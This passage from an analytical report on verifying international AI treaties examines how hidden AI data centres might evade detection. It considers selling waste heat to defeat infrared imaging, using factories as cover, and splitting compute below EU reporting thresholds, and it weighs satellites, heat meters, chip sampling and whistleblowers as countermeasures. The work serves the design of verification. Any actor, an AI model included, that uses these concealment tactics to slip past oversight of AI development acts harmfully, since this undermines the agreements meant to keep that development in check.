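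The German government's bill of June 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), would cut most national rules back to the EU minimum. It would count only sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT power as data centres, whereas the existing act starts at 300 kW of connected load. Operators would have to reuse heat only if a suitable network is nearby, according to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026). Parliament first debated the bill on 24 September, and an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, gave November as the expected date of the final vote. The 2023 quotas remain in force until the bill becomes law.

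Even the existing quotas would hardly change how a site looks from outside. An operator could meet the 20% quota by exporting all its heat for 73 days, from about mid-December to the end of February, and releasing it outdoors for the rest of the year. The quotas also apply only to new data centres, while many of the chips a treaty verifier would look for may be in older buildings.

### What changes for an observer

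Selling heat affects photographs less than it affects the other evidence. The backup coolers stand outside all year, and an analyst who counts their fans gets the same capacity estimate as if the site sold no heat. An overhead photograph of D4 shows only a park because Infomaniak built the site underground, not because it sells heat. A warehouse site with the same heat contract would have coolers on its roof or beside its wall. The contract does make an underground site more practical, because the ventilation has to carry the full load only during outages.

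Selling the waste heat largely does disguise a site in infrared images. A running cooler stands out best on winter nights, when a site that sells its heat has none left to release. In the example with 1,000 flats, the coolers would be cold from November to March while the servers ran at full power. An analyst could easily conclude that the building was not yet in use, as SynMax did from the cold machines in Vineland.

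A summer image would correct the mistake at that site, but not at one like D4, where the coolers may run only during outages. An observer who already knew which building to watch and got one clear image a week would have a five in seven chance of seeing the coolers running during a five-day network shutdown.

The heat is released somewhere else, but this rarely helps an observer find the site. In the example, each flat gets about 1.3 kW, the same as it would have got from a gas boiler, so the neighbourhood doesn't become any warmer. The buried pipe may show up as a faint warm line in a sharp infrared image, the kind heating companies use to find leaks, but the line would look the same whatever was heating the water.

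At a site with a cooling tower, heat sales also distort the water records. If the site sells its winter heat, the tower uses water only in the warmer months, as an office building's tower does, so winter meter readings no longer help to tell the two apart. In the example, annual water use would fall from about 17,300 to 5,800 m³, and an analyst who didn't account for the heat sales would estimate 0.33 MW of heat instead of 1 MW. The July bill would give 0.83 MW, so an observer who suspects heat sales can get a closer estimate from the summer months.

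**Noise.** Idle fans are silent, so the neighbours would hear less in winter, but the usual noise would return in summer.

The servers draw the same electrical power wherever the heat goes. An on-site heat pump adds to the total, by 0.33 MW in the example. SuisseEnergie reports that SIG had to enlarge D4's electrical connection and that the project needed a bigger fibre-optic cable. An ordinary heating plant would not need both.

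In principle, a site could turn some of its heat back into electricity. EPFL (2026), the technical university in Lausanne, reports that its Heating Bits research project sends 86.6% of the recovered processor heat to a heating network and turns 10% back into electricity, though much of that work is still design and simulation. Even if the system performs as hoped, a 1 MW site would still need 0.9 MW from the grid.

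An observer with both the electricity and the heat readings can learn more by comparing them. In winter the example site draws 1 MW of electricity for the servers and 0.33 MW for the heat pump, and delivers 1.33 MW of heat, a ratio of one to one. An ordinary heat pump plant, which collects heat from a river or the air, would deliver three or four times as much heat as the electricity it used. A site that claimed to be an ordinary heat pump plant but delivered only as much heat as the electricity it drew would need an explanation.

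An electric boiler also has a ratio of about one to one, so the observer would have to rule that out. Timing should usually help, because boiler operators prefer hours when electricity is cheap and run their boilers little in summer, while a busy computing site draws much the same power day and night, all year.

### The customer keeps records too

A network operator that buys heat has to measure it. A heat meter records the water's flow rate and its temperatures in the supply and return pipes, and the operator bills or pays by the megawatt-hour. For an observer, the meter reading is a better measurement than any photograph. If the meter reads 1.33 MW and the COP is between 3 and 5, the servers and their building are giving off between 0.89 and 1.07 MW. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment are accurate only to within a factor of 1.4.

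However, the meter counts only the heat the network takes. In the example, it would show 0.2 MW in July, so the highest monthly reading is the one to use. Even that is a lower limit if the site could have supplied more heat.

D4 also left many other records of its size in other organisations' files. Infomaniak had to show the city and canton of Geneva that the project's noise, emissions and appearance would cause no harm. It negotiated a contract with SIG, and the canton's energy office contributed to the cost. SIG also changed the order in which its heating plants switch on, so that the data centre's steady heat would replace gas. Infomaniak expects this to save 3,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equivalent to about 18 GWh of gas that the network no longer buys.

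Infomaniak publishes D4's performance on a live monitoring page, and its press release lists Nvidia A100 and H100 chips among the equipment installed there, a detail that no image of a cooler could have revealed. The release doesn't give the number of chips, but they can't be a large part of the total, because 10,000 servers sharing 1.25 MW average 125 watts each, and a single H100 draws 700 watts.

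Infomaniak wanted people to know, but an operator with something to hide would not issue a press release, and the other records are less open than D4's. According to the netzpolitik.org article, the German register of data centres, first published in August 2026, names 319 of an estimated 1,000 sites that have to report. Another 166 reported anonymously. Bothe (2026), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that the economics ministry's April draft added an exception for trade secrets to the duty to publish figures for each site. According to the Bundestag's summary, the bill would also end most companies' duty to report usable waste heat. That would remove a list of places with a lot of spare heat, which is close to the list a searcher would want.

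An inspector with legal powers could still ask the heating companies who supplies their heat. Each network has few suppliers, and its operator knows exactly where each one is connected. In a country where most networks belong to public utilities, asking all of them would take much less effort than photographing every roof.

### When the buyer is a factory

Selling heat to a factory can hide more than selling it to a city. If the factory runs all year, it takes the heat in summer too, and the site's coolers may stay cold except during breakdowns and holidays. If the factory is next door or in the same building, no pipe has to cross a street and no utility has to be involved. The factory also provides an ordinary explanation for warm air, large fans and a strong electrical connection. Teague and colleagues judge that underground sites and sites disguised as industry are likelier ways to evade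 a treaty than underwater sites.

Few factories are suitable. Many need steam, and a heat pump that has to reach 120°C or more from lukewarm water loses much of its advantage. The best matches are low-temperature uses such as drying, fish farming, laundries and some food processing. Greenhouses are a weaker match because they need little heating in summer. If a factory that takes the heat closes for two weeks, the servers need full backup cooling until it reopens.

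Outsiders can then check whether the factory does enough business to use the heat. A dryer that uses 1 MW of heat should handle around 50 tonnes of fresh wood a day, which would require a corresponding number of lorries. If it handles only five tonnes, most of the heat is going somewhere else. A factory that buys much less gas and much more electricity than its competitors might also attract attention, although one that replaced gas with electric heating for climate reasons would look the same.

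Getting the figures is the harder problem. A public utility may have to open its accounts, but a private factory can treat its energy use and output as trade secrets. If the factory and the computers have the same owner, there may be no heat meter, because no one has to be billed for the heat. The electricity supplier would then be the only outsider with a measurement, and in a dispute between states it might side with the suspect. An observer without inspection rights might learn only that the factory seems to use a lot of power.

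### The reactors that heated Tomsk

Plutonium production reactors are a precedent on a much larger scale. Zhang and von Hippel list two at Seversk in Siberia, ADE-4 and ADE-5, which began operating in 1965 and 1968 and could each produce 1,900 MW of heat. They supplied heat and electricity to Seversk and the nearby city of Tomsk, where winters are long and very cold. They still had tall cooling towers, as did two of the three other reactors at Seversk.

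So even selling heat to a whole Siberian city did not remove the need for visible cooling, which supports the inference about backup equipment from the small example. A third reactor, which heated the town of Zheleznogorsk, used the Yenisey River for cooling instead of towers.

The comparison has limits. A reactor that makes electricity must release a lot of heat from its turbines whether or not anybody wants hot water. It also keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it always needs cooling, while servers can be switched off. The article doesn't show how the plumes changed between summer and winter. The vapour in the 1971 satellite photograph of Seversk is at towers that probably served two other reactors, EI-2 and ADE-3, so the photograph can't show whether heat sales would have misled someone watching ADE-4 or ADE-5.

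By 2000 Russia had stopped making plutonium for weapons, but these three reactors were still running, and still producing plutonium as a by-product, because people depended on their heat. The United States and Russia agreed to monitor that plutonium until the reactors could be closed or converted. The two at Seversk closed only in 2008, after the United States had helped pay for coal-fired heating to replace their heat.

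A small AI site would rarely be so hard to replace. Geneva's network still has gas boilers that could make up for the loss of D4's 1.7 MW. A laundry or fish farm that had given up its own boiler would find the heat harder to replace, and its owner would have good reason to object if a regulator ordered the computers next door to stop.

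## What changes when the computing is spread over many small sites?

An operator with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW of IT power, which could be split across ten sites of 1 MW or a hundred of 0.1 MW. The total heat would rise slightly, because the air conditioners typical of very small sites use more electricity than a large site's chillers and cooling towers. Total water use would stay the same if every site had a cooling tower. But each site would have fewer signs large enough for somebody to notice or record.

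| | One site of 10 MW | Ten sites of 1 MW | A hundred sites of 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at each site | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Heat from all sites on a hot day | 11.4 MW (towers and water-cooled chillers) | 12.5 MW (air-cooled chillers) | 13.3 MW (packaged air conditioners) |
| Does the cooling look unusual? | Yes, on a small building | Only if the fans far exceed what the floor area needs | No |
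| Warming of a 100-metre Landsat pixel | 0.3 K | 0.03 K | 0.003 K |
| Warming of a 3.5-metre HotSat-2 pixel | About 10 K, over many pixels | 6 to 10 K | At most 2.4 K |
| Make-up water at each site, if it has a tower | 474 m³ a day | 47 m³ a day | 4.7 m³ a day |
| New York tower register, if it has a tower | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| English licence to pump that water | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
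| EU data-centre report | Required | Required | Not required |
| Flats that could use two thirds of each site's heat | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If the single large site (first column) is split into ten (second column), an observer mainly loses sight of the unusual equipment. Most of the records remain, and there are more of them, since an owner who obeyed the law would file ten EU reports instead of one. If the computing is split further into a hundred sites of 0.1 MW (third column), most of the records disappear as well. Those sites would file no EU reports, although together they hold as many chips as the single large site.

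A treaty could instead count chips that are networked together as one cluster, wherever they are, as the MIRI draft does. That would close the legal gap, but it wouldn't make any of the hundred buildings easier to find.

Newer chips would lower the power figures throughout the table. With the hardware that Epoch AI projects for the last building in Omaha, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 2 MW. Splitting them across even ten sites would bring each site to 0.2 MW, below the EU threshold.

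### Can the pieces work together?

Spreading chips over many sites is less attractive if they can no longer train one model together. Scher and Thiergart expect this obstacle to shrink. They point out that Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres, and that researchers have found ways for distant groups of chips to exchange results less often. They suggest that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford to split its chips over 20 sites, even if this made the training run 30% more expensive.

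The Gemini example is weaker evidence for the smallest sites, because Google joined groups of 4,096 chips over its own fast network, which is very different from joining groups of 100 chips over ordinary lines. But some work needs no such connection. For example, a hundred sites could each answer users' requests with a copy of the same finished model.

Joint training might also create a new sign. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that intercepting communications would reveal a training run, because the distinctive traffic between chips stays on the building's internal network. If the chips are spread over a hundred buildings, some of that traffic has to travel between buildings. Encryption would hide its content, but not necessarily its volume or timing.

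### The odds of finding at least one

If an observer has the same chance *p* of finding each of *n* sites, and each find is independent of the others, then:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The term (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is the chance of missing every site. Suppose the observer has a 40% chance of finding the single 10 MW site, a 5% chance for each 1 MW site and a 0.5% chance for each 0.1 MW site. The chance of finding at least one is then 40% for one site, 40% for ten and 39% for a hundred. These probabilities and the others below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

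Spreading the computing therefore helps conceal it only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the site's size. This is a rule of thumb, exact only when the probabilities are small. If the chance fell exactly in proportion to size, to 4% and 0.4%, the observer would find at least one site about 33% of the time, rather than 40%, because the observer would sometimes find two or three sites, and the extra finds don't count towards "at least one".

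The break-even point is higher if the large site is easy to find. If the observer has a 95% chance of finding the 10 MW site, they would need a 26% chance for each of the ten sites, or 3% for each of the hundred, to do as well. We can't tell whether 26% is realistic from the four small sites that Clymer's classifier missed, because those misses are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from nearly zero to about half. For 0.1 MW sites, whose cooling looks like any shop's, even 3% seems optimistic from cooling evidence alone.

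If the 30% penalty meant 30% more chips, the operator would need 13 sites of 1 MW instead of ten, which would make it easier to detect. If each site had a 5% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 40% to 49%.

However, an observer who finds one 0.1 MW site has found only 1% of the chips, while one who finds the 10 MW site has found them all. Finding one small site may be enough to prove that somebody broke the agreement, but the other 99 can keep running unless the first one leads to them.

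### One find can lead to others

*The New York Times* had reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, and Epoch AI knew that some were in Madison County but not exactly where. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and found buildings there that could be data centres. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

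Location can link sites too. Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany.

Both examples involve large new buildings, and in Mississippi a newspaper had already narrowed the search. A converted warehouse and a former bank share no architecture, even if both house servers. But somebody who equips a hundred sites will probably order the same container or condensers many times, from few suppliers, and use few installers. Suppliers' order records may then be more useful than roof design for linking the sites. If finding one site raised the chance of finding each of the other 99 from 0.5% to 20%, the observer could expect to find about 20 more.

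A shared design can also make the observer miss every site at once, and the formula above doesn't account for this. Suppose the observer's method has a 10% chance of working on the design and, if it works, a 5% chance of finding each of the hundred sites, or five on average. The average chance per site is still 0.5%, but the chance of finding at least one site drops from 39% to 10%. The 39% estimate is therefore too high if all the sites look alike and the observer doesn't know what to look for.

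### Ten thousand innocent buildings

The calculation so far has ignored buildings that contain no AI chips, which are nearly all the buildings in any real search. Suppose an observer screens a million buildings, of which 100 are undeclared 0.1 MW sites. At the 1% error rate used earlier, the screen correctly flags 50 of the sites but also wrongly flags about 10,000 ordinary buildings. Only about one in 200 of the flagged buildings is an undeclared site.

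A second sign makes the list much shorter if it is independent of the first, meaning that ordinary buildings with the first sign are no more likely than other ordinary buildings to have the second. Each sign in the table is assumed to have the same two error rates.

| Signs required | Ordinary buildings left | Real sites left, of 100 | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
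| Two | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| Three | 1 | 12 or 13 | 93% |

Requiring each extra sign also excludes half of the remaining real sites. This loss is usually acceptable because inspections are scarce. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors who chose 18 addresses at random would have about a 9% chance of reaching at least one real site if they used the one-sign list, and about a 99% chance if they used the two-sign list.

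These figures assume the screen finds half of the sites, which is optimistic at 0.1 MW. Combining signs removes false alarms but can't make up for a sign that is barely detectable. At the 0.5% detection rate used earlier, the first screen would catch half a site on average, along with 10,000 ordinary buildings, and requiring a second sign would almost certainly discard any real site it caught.

Independent signs are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, which they call independent because a building that looks normal may still draw an abnormal amount of power. That is true of the computing site but less true of the false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten list hospitals, hotels and refrigerated supermarkets both among customers with a steady load around the clock and among buildings with chillers like those of a 1 MW site. If half of the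 10,000 flagged buildings also had a steady electrical load, the second sign would leave 5,000 of them, not 100.

A better second sign would have a different cause, such as a delivery of servers. The forum proposal *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* takes a similar approach, linking building permits, grid connection requests, job advertisements, satellite images and water data in one network to find combinations that suggest hidden construction or training. The idea is sensible, but several of the American data sources it names are too coarse for small sites. The Census Bureau's survey of building permits covers new housing, and the Energy Information Administration's electricity browser gives totals for states and power plants, not for individual customers. Job advertisements might be more useful, but a 1 MW site may not need to place any.

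### What treaty proposals expected of satellites

Early proposals were fairly hopeful about using heat to find data centres. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues put satellite and aerial images first in their list of ten verification methods. They called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. They did not calculate how large a site would have to be for this to work.

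They warned that methods that need no cooperation from the suspected country are weaker when the computing is spread over several smaller sites. They recommended combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another, which they call the "Swiss cheese" model because the holes in stacked slices don't line up.

Scher and Thiergart thought satellites could easily be put to use within a year, but expected less from them. They doubted that ordinary images could distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. They suggested using infrared images to look for buildings that stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because the chips run constantly. The temperature of outdoor machines follows the weather, so the difference between their temperature and that of the surrounding air would be a steadier guide.

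Overall, they judged that verification is unlikely to depend heavily on searching for secret data centres, except under agreements that cover only very large sites, with more than about 50,000 AI chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives satellites an even smaller role. It describes six main layers of verification, three based on technical monitoring of chips and three on people, and places satellite and infrared images among 15 supplements, which are methods that cover too little or that a determined state could evade.

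The paper still describes an indirect benefit of satellite imagery. A state that wants to keep a data centre out of satellite images might build it under water, but it would then need one of the few companies with the right experience, whose employees could reveal the project. The argument is weaker for small sites. An operator with a single rack in an ordinary office doesn't need a specialist contractor to hide it, because satellite images would show only an ordinary office building.

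### Which part fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: making sure that known chips are used within the rules, that new chips reach monitored sites, and that nobody has hidden capacity. They argue that the first two remain manageable as sites shrink, because inspectors can monitor each known chip individually and only a few companies can make new ones. The third gets harder because there is less to see at each site and more ordinary buildings resemble it. They conclude that finding hidden capacity fails first, after which inspectors would be monitoring only the computers that owners choose to show them.

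A state that can violate an agreement in several ways will presumably choose the one least likely to get it caught, so strong monitoring of known chips doesn't make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

The other two proposals offer ways to look for hidden chips without searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart would have countries register their AI chips and let inspectors check a random sample. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 30 chips chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or 96%. That chance is the same whether the missing chips are in one building or a hundred, which isn't true of the chance of finding them by searching rooftops.

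The sample can only reveal chips that somebody declared. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to start from old sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after more tracing, which would be enough for a hundred hidden stocks of 10,000. The reply is therefore weaker for chips sold before a treaty begins.

Whistleblowers could help with the older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect fewer reports from each small site because it employs fewer people, but the total across all sites could be higher or lower. If a 10 MW site employs 30 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 26%. A hundred small sites with one caretaker each would raise that to 63%, but if ten travelling technicians served all hundred, it would be 10%. Spreading out the chips also doesn't reduce the number of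 people who design the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, but warns that automation could shrink such teams.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept part of the reply, but they don't conclude that most research should go into detection, since progress on the other two tasks may be easier.

Cooling evidence is therefore useful once some other source has narrowed the search. If a former employee names a business park with 1,000 buildings, a screen with a 1% error rate wrongly flags ten ordinary buildings instead of 10,000, and inspectors could visit all ten within a week or two. Nuclear inspectors already use satellite images this way. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states have declared against such images and uses them to plan its inspections.
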